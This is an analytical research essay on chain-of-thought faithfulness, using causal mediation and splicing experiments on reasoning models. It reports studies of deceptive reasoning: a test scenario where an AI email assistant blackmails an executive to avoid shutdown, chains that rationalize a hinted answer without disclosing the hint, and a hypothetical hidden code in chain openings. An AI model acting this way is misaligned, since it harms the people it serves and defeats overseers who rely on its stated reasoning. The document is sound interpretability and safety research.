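Only the two paths that run from the question through the fact and then separate depend on the sampler. For whole chains, the choice of sampler mattered only for single runs, but here it changes an average. Researchers face this choice in practice, and Chatzi and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B-Instruct with both Gumbel-max and inverse-transform sampling. With either sampler, replaying a run with its original random numbers kept the new text closer to the old than fresh sampling did, so both samplers link what the model writes in the two worlds. The problem disappears at temperature zero, because each question then has only one fact.

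The path from the question through the conclusion alone is the same in all three programs. Its effect is the contrast between the plain run and $Y(q^*, C_1(q^*), C_2(q, C_1(q^*)))$, in which the fact takes its plain value throughout. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) targets this narrower effect. An experimenter can measure it by having the model recall a fact without the hint, draw a conclusion with the hint, and answer with the hint removed.

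An experimenter can take the conclusion from a hinted run and paste it after a fact from a separate plain run. If the runs are independent, the result is 24 points. This is a legitimate interventional effect, but it equals the path-specific effect only for the program that draws a new number for each question.

### Which effects experiments can determine

Pearl defined path-specific effects in general and gave the path through both steps as an example. He wrote that the effect along this path "is not identified even in Markovian models", meaning models with independent error terms. He left readers to work out which path-specific effects are identified.

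Avin and colleagues call a variable a recanting witness if it lies on an active path from cause to outcome and also has a blocked path to the outcome. Their rule is that if an effect has a recanting witness, even the results of every possible experiment on the variables don't determine the effect. If it has none and the errors are independent, those results do determine it. Steen and Vansteelandt describe the requirement that there be no recanting witness as edge consistency, which means that each arrow leaving the cause may have only one value of the cause assigned to it.

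The 2005 paper uses the example of AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Researchers might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics as they would without AZT. Experiments can't settle this because pneumonia also affects survival directly, so it would have to be at its level with AZT for the direct path and at its level without AZT for the path through antibiotics. Experiments can answer the same question about painkillers, since in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

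To prove the rule, Avin and colleagues construct two models that give the same results in every experiment but different values for a path-specific effect. One outcome has probability 0 in one model and 1/6 in the other. The models differ only in how an unobserved random value determines the witness, much like the two programs above. They also note that the problem doesn't arise in linear models. If the fact and the conclusion each added a fixed amount to the language model's score for B, the average would depend only on how often each occurs, not on how often they occur together.

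### Cutting the chain and letting the model continue

The effect through an opening segment has no recanting witness. We take the first part of a hinted chain, place it after the plain question, and let the model write everything else. In the two-step case this is $Y(q^*, C_1(q), C_2(q^*, C_1(q)))$, where the fact has its hinted value throughout. For the first $i$ sentences of a longer chain, written $C_{\le i}$, the effect is

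$$\text{NIE}_i = \sum_{c} P(C_{\le i}(q) = c)\; E[Y \mid q^*, c] \;-\; E[Y(q^*)],$$

where the model continues from $c$ with only the plain question in view. This is an ordinary natural indirect effect with the opening as the mediator. Everything after the cut becomes part of how the model gets from the opening to its answer. The effect is zero when $i$ is zero and equals the NIE of the whole chain when $i$ reaches the last sentence.

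Plotting it against $i$ gives a curve, but the rise at one sentence is not the effect through that sentence alone. In the two-step example, the curve stays at zero after the fact, because the model never concludes B without the hint, and rises to 60 points after the conclusion. The effect through the conclusion alone is only 40 points. The rise is larger because the conclusion follows a fact written under the hint, and such a fact favours B more often than one written without it.

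Macar, Bogdan and colleagues measured curves of this kind in *Thought Branches*. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B exam questions with and without Chua and Evans's professor hint, which always pointed to a wrong option, and sampled 100 answers to each version. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they hand-picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then, for every sentence in that chain, they gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the chain up to and including that sentence, and sampled 100 continuations.

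The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually along the chain, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. An earlier post on the experiment, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, gives an example. If a model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time with no transplanted text and 30% of the time after the first 8 sentences of a 30-sentence chain, those sentences have added 20 percentage points.

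### Nudged reasoning

The researchers call this pattern "nudged reasoning". On their account, the hint slightly shifts many of the choices a model makes while writing a chain of thought, such as which fact to bring up, how to phrase it and whether to recheck a doubtful step. In the post, they suggest that a hint pointing to an option might raise the chance of a sentence in its favour appearing from 5% to 10%, though they hadn't tested this systematically.

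Small shifts at single steps can add up to a large effect on the answer. Suppose a chain consists of 21 independent choices, each of which favours B with probability 0.4 without the hint and 0.5 with it, and the model answers B if most of the choices favour B. The hint then raises the share of B answers from 17.4% to 50%, although it shifts each choice by only 10 percentage points.

The same invented model shows a difficulty with the experiment. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues transplanted only chains that had ended in the hinted answer. Any such chain will tend to lead towards that answer, whether or not a hint had anything to do with it. The table gives the share of B answers after moving the first choices of a chain to the plain question:

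| Choices transplanted | All hinted chains | Hinted chains ending in B | All plain chains | Plain chains ending in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.4% | 17.4% | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| 7 | 26.6% | 35.6% | 17.4% | 32.4% |
| 14 | 37.8% | 60.1% | 17.4% | 52.6% |
| 21 | 50.0% | 100% | 17.4% | 100% |

Only the column for all hinted chains gives natural indirect effects, which are 9.2, 20.4 and 32.6 points at the three later cuts. The curve for hinted chains that end in B is much steeper, but most of its rise also appears in plain chains that end in B. A gradual rise in chains selected for their answer therefore shows that the model moves towards its answer gradually, but it is weak evidence of how much the hint contributed.

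Running the experiment on unselected chains would solve this without a separate control. If the model continues its own plain chains under the plain question, the average stays flat, because this reproduces ordinary runs. Any departure from the flat line in a random sample of hinted chains would then be an effect of the hint. This version would take more computation, because one chain per question would no longer give a precise estimate for that question.

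Other evidence for nudging doesn't depend on the 40 chains. Across the full set of chains, the word "Wait", which often precedes a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. According to the post, a classifier that used only word frequencies distinguished hinted from unhinted chains with 65% to 75% accuracy. The sentences whose probability the hint raised most also tended to be the ones that most raised the rate of the hinted answer. The researchers found that hints affect corrections, but found no evidence that hints work entirely by suppressing them.

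Hinted chains were also hard to spot. In a few informal tests, the researchers asked other models to find the flaw in a hinted chain. Weaker models found no flaw, and much stronger ones often accepted the argument even though they could easily answer the question on their own.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, report a much more abrupt process. They measured the probability of each answer at the end of every reasoning step and found that models typically go from changing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ends. Stopping at that point shortened chains by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance. The two findings may be compatible, because Scalena and colleagues measured the answer the model would give immediately, whereas a model given a transplanted opening can reason further and change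 its mind. The chance of eventually answering B can climb for many sentences before B becomes the model's current guess.

### Misleading evidence and bare assertions in medicine

In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (September 2026), the medical study discussed earlier, Linzmayer and Elhadad used transplant resampling to compare two kinds of misleading cue, a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option and a simple statement that the wrong option was correct. They used 20 chains for each kind, all from the model that Macar, Bogdan and colleagues had used. Because the chains were long, with a median of 77 sentences, they cut only after every fourth sentence, but the experiment still took 28,870 continuations.

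With fabricated evidence, the rate of the wrong answer reached 50% at a median of 0.35 of the way through the chain, compared with 0.72 for a bare assertion. Averaged over the whole chain, the rate had a median of 0.56 for evidence and 0.24 for assertions. Linzmayer and Elhadad suggest that false evidence shapes the reasoning early, while an asserted answer has its effect closer to the conclusion.

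This is plausible, since a model can start reasoning from a clinical claim at once but can do little with a letter until it compares the options. However, these chains too had all ended in the misleading answer. The authors acknowledge that they can't distinguish the late rise under assertions from a model's ordinary tendency to settle on an answer late, because they have no matching chains written without a cue. They also used only one chain per question, so the two groups of 20 contain different questions. Selecting chains that end in the misleading answer would by itself make both curves rise, but it wouldn't obviously make one rise so much earlier, so I give more weight to the difference between the cues than to the shape of either curve.

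A mirror experiment then used 40 chains that the model had written with a cue in the prompt but that ended in an answer other than the misleading one. The rate of the misleading answer fell to 50% at 0.29 of the chain's length for evidence and at 0.55 for assertions. The cue stayed in the prompt when the model continued, and the question never changed. The curves therefore show how the model becomes less likely to give the misleading answer as a cued chain progresses, and they don't measure an indirect effect.

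After a complete chain that had originally led to a different answer, the median rate of the misleading answer was still 28% when the cue was a bare assertion, compared with 3% when it was evidence. The assertion may have affected the answer directly. Placing the same chains after the question without the cue would test this.

### Recurring kinds of sentence

One can also measure how much of an effect passes through sentences of a particular kind, wherever they occur. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. They varied only the name on each résumé, to suggest a different sex and ethnicity. They sampled 500 chains for each version, sorted the sentences from each résumé's chains into 32 clusters by meaning, and had the model continue once from each sentence. They defined a cluster's effect as the average change in the rate of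 "yes" decisions after the model wrote a sentence from that cluster.

Most effects were small. On one résumé, a sentence noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the interview rate by 5.9 percentage points. On another, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised it by 7.5 points. Sentences that favoured an interview also tended to be more common for the names the model favoured overall, but the correlation was modest ($r = 0.25$).

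The researchers also fitted a regression with 16 sentence clusters as mediators. On average, the sentences accounted for 77.5% of the difference between names suggesting a Black woman and names suggesting a White man, although the mediation was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. This figure comes from ordinary runs without resampling, so earlier text confounds the effect of each sentence on the decision. Even when the prompt is fixed, that text varies from run to run and affects both the next sentence and the decision. In one example from the paper, chains containing "Therefore, the answer is no" led to a "no" 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had a minuscule effect because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

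The regression also avoids the recanting witness only by assuming that each kind of sentence adds a fixed amount to the outcome, whatever else the chain contains. Resampling doesn't need this assumption, but it measures only a sentence's effect on the decision, which is one part of the path from the name through the sentence to the decision. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, similarly estimate how much each unit of a given chain affects the probability of the text that follows. Their method takes little compute, since the number of passes through the model grows only in proportion to the number of units, but it would have to be combined with a change of question to measure the effect of a hint.

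## How models react to reasoning written for another question

Splicing in reasoning written for another question can create a mismatch that a model would almost never produce by itself, such as a question about 13 pencils followed by reasoning about 12. When GPT-4 was given steps written for different numbers, it treated them as incorrect and wrote new ones. If models react this way, a splice may measure how they handle reasoning that doesn't fit the question rather than how they use their own.

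A natural effect is still well defined when the reasoning was written for another question, because the network gives some answer $Y(q, c)$ after any text $c$, however unlikely. Consistency also holds, since the model's state depends only on the text and not on who wrote it. The model can therefore "notice" a splice only in the sense that something in the text, such as the wrong number of pencils, changes how it uses the rest. The mismatch does make the measured effect harder to interpret, because that effect may be a poor guide to ordinary runs.

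### Altered digits in three-digit sums

In the Brown University study *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They prepared 256 chains in one format, each adding two three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the chain computes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546, and states the sum twice more. The researchers changed one number, such as changing the second 511 to 611, and checked whether the model continued with 641 or still wrote 541.

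The model followed the edit 39.3% of the time, averaged over five steps. Even when it only had to copy the final sum from the previous step, it followed the edit about half the time.

The researchers then let the model continue freely. Two people labelled 60 of the continuations, and a Claude model labelled all 3,072:

| What the model did after the error | Human labels | Claude's labels |
|---|---|---|
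| Acknowledged the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added an unneeded step that led back to the right sum | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Reasoned with the error, then gave the right sum anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The last two rows look like attempts to justify an answer the model already had. In one case, an edit had changed 252 + 175 to 252 + 500, and the model subtracted 325 to get 427. The first row is harder to interpret because the model may have been either checking its work or reconciling the edit with a sum it had already computed.

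Two further experiments examined the model's internals at the step 511 + 30, where it had followed the edit only 21.1% of the time. In the first, Kang and colleagues left the text alone and replaced the number's internal vector with one from a run on another addition, one layer at a time. This mostly produced the altered sum between layers 5 and 19, while at earlier or later layers the model mostly kept the original. They suggest that the early layers mark a number that doesn't fit, and that a vector copied in after those layers lacks the mark. But a vector from the middle layers may also hold more information about the other addition than the digits do, which would make replacing it a stronger intervention than editing the text.

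The second experiment is more convincing. The researchers recorded attention patterns (how much each token attends to each earlier one) in 20 unedited runs on other additions. When they imposed these patterns on the model as it read the edited chains, it followed the edit 73.3% of the time. With patterns from 20 edited runs, it did so only 14.7% of the time, so fixing the attention patterns doesn't by itself explain the high rate. In unedited runs, this step seems to depend heavily on the number before it, and the edit seems to shift the model's attention elsewhere.

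The effect of freezing varied by step. At the step that first restates the final sum, freezing either set of patterns made the model follow the edit less often, perhaps because freezing damages other mechanisms. Without freezing, a distilled DeepSeek model followed edits much more often than this model did.

The result most relevant to splices is in an appendix. The number 511 appears twice in the chain. Changing only the first copy altered the next sum in 9.4% of cases, compared with 21.1% for changing only the second and 100% for changing both. Similarly, when the researchers changed both final statements of the sum, the model gave the altered answer 99.2% of the time, although the question still contained the original numbers. So the model seems to react mainly to contradictions within the chain. A spliced chain is internally consistent and contradicts only the question, so 39.3% is a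 poor guide to how often a model would follow one.

### Whole chains written for a nearby question

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, came closer to a real splice. They had a model slightly modify 2,064 maths, science and coding questions so that the answers changed. Distilled DeepSeek-R1 models wrote chains for the modified questions, and the researchers placed these chains after the original questions. In one example, a question about $p(8)$ for a degree-5 polynomial was followed by reasoning about $p(6)$ for a degree-3 polynomial.

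When asked, most of the models could tell that such a chain solved a different question. Yet their accuracy fell sharply when they had to continue from the whole chain, even though they were free to correct it. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped, but accuracy still reached only about half its normal level at most. A model can evidently recognize a mismatch when asked and still be led astray by the chain. (Each chain came from one of five models chosen at random, so most were not the tested model's own.)

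von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, seem to find the opposite. Their nine reasoning models mostly recovered from seven kinds of edit, one of which inserted the opening of a chain on an unrelated topic. But most of these edits changed only one step of a correct chain the model had written itself, and every model had already solved all the problems. The correct steps before the edit were still there to build on.

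Models often expressed doubt as they recovered, with words such as "wait", and irrelevant or misleading text could lengthen a chain by more than 200%. A splice therefore measures the effect of an opening rather than of a whole chain, unless the experimenter ends the reasoning where the pasted text ends.

How often an error in the chain misleads a model also depends on the difficulty of the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one step of a correct chain, removed the steps after it and had Gemma-2-9B-IT continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, 22.3% on the exam questions of MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The kind of error explains little of this difference. Verbal errors in GSM8K chains misled the model 6.5% of the time, while numerical errors in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep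 arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time.

A model that can solve a problem without its chain of thought can answer directly when the chain looks wrong. Swapping easy questions could therefore produce a large direct effect even in a model that normally takes its answer from the chain.

### Noticing and saying so

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked four open-weight reasoning models whether they had noticed changes to their reasoning. The models did no better than chance unless warned that someone might have altered it. With the warning they did slightly better, but often not significantly so, even when another model's chain for the same problem had replaced their entire chain.

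Models were much better at locating an irrelevant inserted step than a paraphrased or deleted one. When told that their chain contained an inserted step, they located it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time on one set of exam questions, compared with low single-digit rates for the other two changes. A chain about a very different question would probably stand out too, but a chain written for a question without a hint might not stand out when placed after the hinted version.

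A model's answer can also change without the model reporting that anything is wrong. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and inserted text that argued against their usual choice. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it appeared, and never disowned text it had written. Across models, how well a model detected insertions was almost unrelated to how often it returned to its usual answer ($r = 0.08$). With inserted reasoning, Opus returned to its usual answer without disowning the text in 25% of trials, and disowned the text but still followed it in 11%.

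The two reactions also had different triggers. Anthropic's models disowned reasoning more often when it was rewritten in another model's style, but the rewriting had little consistent effect on their answers. Those depended mainly on what the text argued for. A spliced chain is in the model's own style, so the model may not disown it even when its content changes the answer. A model can also return to its usual answer without detecting the splice, since it may reject the argument on its merits.

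### Handwritten, borrowed and resampled sentences

If models react to implausible text, they should respond differently to text they might have written themselves. *Thought Branches* tests this with a scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some chains lead to blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, for example by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. They wrote some themselves, took some from another model's chains, and took others from the same model's chains in other contexts. For a fourth group, they had the model generate possible next sentences at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

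Handwritten and borrowed sentences changed the blackmail rate very little, with most effects near zero. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, including reductions of up to 100% for some targets. A second scenario, about whistleblowing, gave similar results. The researchers also checked how often an insertion had no visible effect on the text immediately after it, and repeated this check on maths problems:

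| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In maths, the resampled sentences were the most likely to have no visible effect, but their average effect on a five-point scale was slightly larger than the others' (3.84 against 3.49 to 3.59). The paper suggests that corrections in maths depend less on context.

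It concludes that artificial edits can understate how much reasoning influences decisions. That may be right, but the resampled sentences also differ in content from the handwritten ones. One handwritten example is "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a resampled one is "However, that's speculative", which directly follows a speculative plan. The resampled sentence may work better because it is a relevant objection, not because the model was more likely to write it. In a further test, an agent with access to token probabilities wrote the inserted sentences, which still had less effect than resampled ones.

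A spliced chain also comes from another context, but it includes its own context, so these near-zero effects may not hold for whole chains.

### Two readings of a spliced run

Suppose that a model always copies its answer from its chain in ordinary runs. When the chain is about a different number of pencils, it notices in 80% of runs and recalculates from the question, and in the other 20% it copies as usual. At 3 dollars each, 12 pencils cost 36 dollars and 13 cost 39:

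| Question | Chain written for | Share of answers that are 39 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 pencils | 12 pencils | 0% |
| 13 pencils | 12 pencils | 80% |
| 12 pencils | 13 pencils | 20% |
| 13 pencils | 13 pencils | 100% |

The NDE is 80 percentage points and the NIE is 20. A second model that ignored its chain in 80% of all runs, ordinary or spliced, and calculated the answer from the question would produce the same table. So the four runs don't show whether a model uses its chain in every ordinary run, as the first does, or in only a fifth of them, as the second does.

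On one reading, $Y(q, C(q^*))$ correctly measures what the model does with a mismatched question and chain, because detecting the mismatch is one way the two can interact. If a developer planned to show the new question only to the answering pass, 80 points would be the right figure for both models. The interaction term is zero here because recalculating raises the share of 39s in one mismatched run and lowers it by the same amount in the other. If the first model refused to answer whenever it noticed a mismatch, the NDE would be zero, the NIE would be 20 points and the interaction would be 80.

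On the other reading, the effect is meant to describe how the question leads to the answer in an undisturbed run, and the splice has replaced that mechanism with another. Researchers who intervene on internal vectors have the same worry. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions push these vectors outside their natural range. This can be harmless, but it can also activate "hidden pathways", and the paper offers no principled way to classify the harmful cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that such results are evidence about a model's natural mechanism only if the model could plausibly be in the altered state.

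The total effect keeps its meaning on either reading because it compares two ordinary runs. The NDE and the NIE still correctly describe the spliced runs, but on the second reading, a large NDE no longer shows that the model normally bypasses its chain. A large NIE is safer evidence that the chain matters, provided that the mismatch makes the model rely on the chain less rather than more. The results for GPT-OSS-20B suggest that the mismatch reduces this reliance at some steps, but a foreign chain could also confuse a model into following it.

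Ordinary runs could distinguish the two pencil models. Each will sometimes miscalculate in its own chain of thought for 13 pencils. When that happens, the first model will always repeat the mistake in its answer, while the second will repeat it only a fifth of the time.

### Hints, swapped questions and the probability of a chain

The two readings agree when the model might have written the spliced chain for the new question anyway, because the spliced run is then the same as one of its ordinary runs. In the professor's hint example, 90% of plain chains and 30% of hinted chains support the default answer. Runs that pair the hinted question with a chain supporting the default answer therefore already occur, and splicing in plain chains only makes them more common.

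Swapping the question makes a chain of thought less probable than adding a hint does. A chain about 12 pencils usually repeats the number 12. If the model miscopies a number from the question once in a thousand runs, that one token makes the chain about a thousand times less probable when the question says 13. Adding a hint has a smaller effect because a chain written without the hint still reads as a normal attempt at the hinted question.

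A chain written for the hinted question can also read naturally after the unhinted one if it doesn't mention the professor. When *Thought Branches* moved parts of such chains to the unhinted question, the model didn't immediately backtrack.

Experimenters can check for a mismatch by running the same chain through the model after each question and comparing its log-probabilities:

$$R(c) = \log p_\theta(c \mid q^*) - \log p_\theta(c \mid q) = \sum_i \log \frac{p_\theta(t_i \mid q^*, t_{<i})}{p_\theta(t_i \mid q, t_{<i})},$$

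where $t_i$ is the $i$-th token of the chain and $t_{<i}$ is everything before it. The comparison is necessary because any particular long text has a tiny probability under either question. The individual terms also show where the mismatch lies, such as at a number or a name.

In the earlier invented chain of 21 choices, the hint raised the chance that each choice favours B from 0.4 to 0.5. $R$ then averages 0.42 over plain chains, so a typical plain chain is only about 1.5 times less probable with the hint. The single miscopied number would add 6.9 to $R$.

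When $R$ is small for most chains, ordinary runs on $q$ can provide the spliced average without any splicing:

$$E[Y(q, C(q^*))] = E\big[e^{R(C(q))}\, Y(q, C(q))\big].$$

In the running example, treating chains of each kind as alike gives default chains a weight of $0.9/0.3 = 3$ and supportive chains a weight of $0.1/0.7 = 1/7$. The result is $0.3 \times 3 \times 0.25 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{1}{7} \times 0.95 = 0.320$, the same as with splicing. If a few chains have nearly all the weight, positivity fails in practice, and the NDE depends on how the model handles text it would almost never write for that question.

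A large $R$ doesn't prove that the model reacted to the mismatch, since an unusual phrase can make a chain improbable without affecting the answer. If the direct effect is concentrated in the splices with the largest $R$, a reaction to the mismatch is a likely cause, although those chains may also differ in their arguments.

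## What natural effects say about faithfulness

Researchers usually call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. They can't check this directly because they have no independent account of that process. Some researchers therefore define faithfulness in terms of direct and indirect effects, which are easier to measure. *CASE* gives the strictest such definition, under which reasoning is faithful if the question affects the answer only through the chain.

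### Full mediation as a definition

In symbols, the definition requires that

$$p_\theta(y \mid q, c) = p_\theta(y \mid c) \quad \text{for every question } q \text{ and every chain } c.$$

If changing the question makes no difference to the answer once the chain is fixed, then every controlled direct effect is zero, and so is the natural direct effect (NDE) for every pair of questions. The question can still have a large total effect, but all of it goes through the chain.

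The definition requires more than a zero NDE for one pair of questions. The earlier model that follows the professor only after a doubtful chain has an NDE of zero when the plain question is the reference, but not when the hinted question is. The NDE is also an average, so opposite effects can cancel out, as when a hint makes B more likely after half the chains and less likely after the other half. The definition rules out both cases because it applies to each text separately.

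If the question can influence the answer without changing the words of the chain, readers may miss the influence. Otherwise, anything about the question that affected the answer must have left some trace in the text. The weak point of this reasoning is the assumption that a reader would recognize the trace.

*CASE* treats the definition as equivalent to the question and the answer being statistically independent given the chain. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* uses nearly the same condition and calls it completeness. In a log of ordinary runs, though, this condition is easier to meet than the definition. Suppose every chain begins by restating the question. Once the chain is known, the question adds no information about the answer. The condition therefore holds even if the model ignores its reasoning and answers straight from the question, a direct effect that a splice would expose.

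A model that answers A to every question also satisfies the definition, because neither the question nor the chain affects its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* therefore also requires that the chain contain enough information to predict the answer, and that changing the chain change the answer.

### Harmless direct effects

Suppose the chain for the temple-mound question ends with "so the culture is Mississippian" and the model then looks up the matching letter. If we swap the first two options and keep the chain, the answer changes from A to B. The direct effect is as large as it can be, yet the chain explains well why the model chose Mississippian.

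*CASE* makes an exception for this, since its attention mask leaves the answer options visible. For true-or-false questions, the mask hides only 80% of the question's tokens, because a chain may end by calling a claim correct without repeating it. A Llama model's accuracy on StrategyQA was 71.4% with the whole question hidden and 76.6% with 80% hidden.

Scoring the option's content instead of its letter would remove the direct effect in the temple-mound example, but other harmless direct effects would remain. For example, adding "reply in French" to the question should change the answer but need not change the reasoning. It makes more sense to require a zero direct effect only for certain changes, such as adding a hint, than for every pair of questions. But someone would then have to decide which changes matter, because the definition would not specify them.

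### A chain that states an answer already chosen

Full mediation can also hold when the reasoning is a rationalization. Suppose a model settles on an answer as soon as it reads the question, choosing B in 70% of runs with a hint and 10% of runs without one. It then writes a paragraph in favour of that answer, ends the paragraph with "the answer is B" or "the answer is A", and copies its final answer from that last line. The natural direct effect is zero and the natural indirect effect is 60 percentage points, so all of the hint's effect goes through the chain.

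Deleting the last line of each paragraph before splicing it in shows how little the argument contributed. Suppose that, without that line, the paragraph for B leads to B 20% of the time after the plain question, and the paragraph for A leads to B 5% of the time. The indirect effect then falls to 0.6 × 15, or 9 points. Even a fully convincing argument wouldn't show that the argument came before the choice, because the model could choose an answer first and then write a convincing argument for it.

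Paul and colleagues noticed that the reasoning used to train models on multiple-choice tasks often contained the answer, and that models fine-tuned on this reasoning learned to copy the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trigonometry problem with the added hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation that reached 4 through some invented arithmetic. An analysis of the model's internals suggested that the intermediate steps had little influence on the answer. If someone placed the whole derivation after the question without the hint, the model might well answer 4 again, because the derivation ends in 4.

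*CASE* acknowledges a related risk in training, where forcing the chain alone to determine the answer from the start may produce poor chains "that simply reveal the answer".

### Nostalgebraist's argument

The blogger nostalgebraist criticizes full mediation as a test of faithfulness in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024). He argues that the answer's depending on the chain alone is neither necessary nor sufficient for the chain to reflect the model's actual reasoning.

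It isn't necessary because a model may work out an easy question before it writes anything. The chain and the answer can then both report the same earlier reasoning:

$$\text{chain} \leftarrow \text{earlier reasoning} \rightarrow \text{answer}.$$

If the model doesn't use the chain in producing its answer, the question's effect is entirely direct, but the chain may still accurately describe what the model did.

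It isn't sufficient because the chain may influence the answer in ways readers can't see. A chain could appear to argue for A on one ground while a hidden code in the text conveys a different one. For example, a model might begin its chain with "First" when the professor favours B and with "To start" otherwise, then use that opening to choose its answer. A splice copies the opening with the rest of the chain, so the NIE includes its effect. This satisfies the definition, although no reader would see the professor's influence. Even without a code, a hint's influence could be almost as hard to find if it slightly shifts many sentences, as in nudged reasoning.

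Nostalgebraist also doubts that full mediation is desirable. In the post's thought experiment, an experimenter asks a subject which language people speak in Paris, then takes control of the subject's voice. The experimenter makes the subject say that everyone in France speaks Italian and begin a sentence naming the language most commonly spoken in Paris. The subject regains control just before the name. "French" is the honest answer, but an experimenter who wants the answer to follow from the preceding words would count it as unfaithful. A model that rejects a corrupted chain of thought about an easy question is in a similar position. More questions are easy for larger models, which is how nostalgebraist explains an experiment in which larger models seemed less faithful.

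This is a good objection to treating every direct effect as deceptive. But even if a chain that the model doesn't use is accurate, training that rewards only correct answers does little to keep it accurate, because errors in the chain wouldn't affect the answer. A developer might therefore want the answer to depend on the chain, even though a chain can be accurate without this.

A direct effect can also produce the right answer while leaving the reader with a false explanation. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 to find the perimeter without mentioning the correction. The correction improves the answer, but anyone who followed the written steps would get a different perimeter.

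### Hints that the chain doesn't mention

Much of the evidence that chains of thought are unfaithful comes from a different test, which checks whether a model mentions a hint that changed its answer. Barez and colleagues cite results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They hold that a faithful chain must be sound, affect the answer and disclose the relevant causes, but need not describe every internal computation.

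But a hint that the chain of thought doesn't mention doesn't necessarily have a direct effect on the answer, as the chain about electrical paths showed. In one of Barez and colleagues' own examples, the prompt falsely states that 5, 12 and 13 cm add up to 32 cm, and the model may copy this sum into its last step without attribution.

Nostalgebraist's post originally blurred this distinction by describing an early experiment on biased prompts as one in which the chains stayed roughly constant while the answers changed. A later note calls that account confused. The correction matters for mediation because the bias must have had a direct effect if the text stayed the same, but the whole effect could have gone through the chain if the text changed to support the new answer.

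Zaman and Srivastava argue that the mention test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A short text can't describe everything that influenced an answer, so leaving out a hint needn't make the rest of the explanation wrong. The test classed at least 80% of chains from their three smaller models as unfaithful, but other tests often gave different results. Replacing such a chain with three dots changed the answer in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with the black-squares hint. Another method trains a model to unlearn one reasoning step at a time and checks whether its answer without a chain changes. For at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B chains that the researchers could test, unlearning at least one step changed the answer.

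They also looked for the hint inside the model by translating its internal vectors into the words those vectors most favoured. In chains that never used words such as "Stanford" or "professor", the vectors still favoured hint-related words near "answer", near contrast words such as "however", and at the numbers that begin new steps. This suggests that the hint was active while the model wrote, but it doesn't show how much the hint affected the text.

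Zaman and Srivastava make a further argument from repeated sampling. They generated 128 chains per question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ chains that reached the hinted answer would mention the hint. Under the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% at $k = 16$ for gemma-3-4b, but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. It barely rose for the other hints. The researchers interpret the steady rise as incompleteness in the chains, and say it wouldn't occur if models were only faithful at random.

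However, random mentions would produce the same pattern. If each chain mentions the hint independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one mention is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If a model mentions a hint in a fraction $p$ of its chains, the chance that at least one of $k = 16$ chains mentions it is 89% when $p$ is 13%, 48% when $p$ is 4%, and 3% when $p$ is 0.2%. So the curves may differ only because models mention some kinds of hint more often than others. In the first case, someone who reads a single chain still has only a 13% chance of seeing the hint mentioned.

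Zaman and Srivastava's mediation results are stronger evidence. A chain that doesn't mention the hint but has a nonzero NIE carries some of the hint's influence on the answer. They conclude that such chains are not purely after-the-fact, which is right if "after-the-fact" means that the chain has no effect on the answer. It doesn't follow that the model reasoned its way to the answer, because the copied last line also produces a nonzero NIE.

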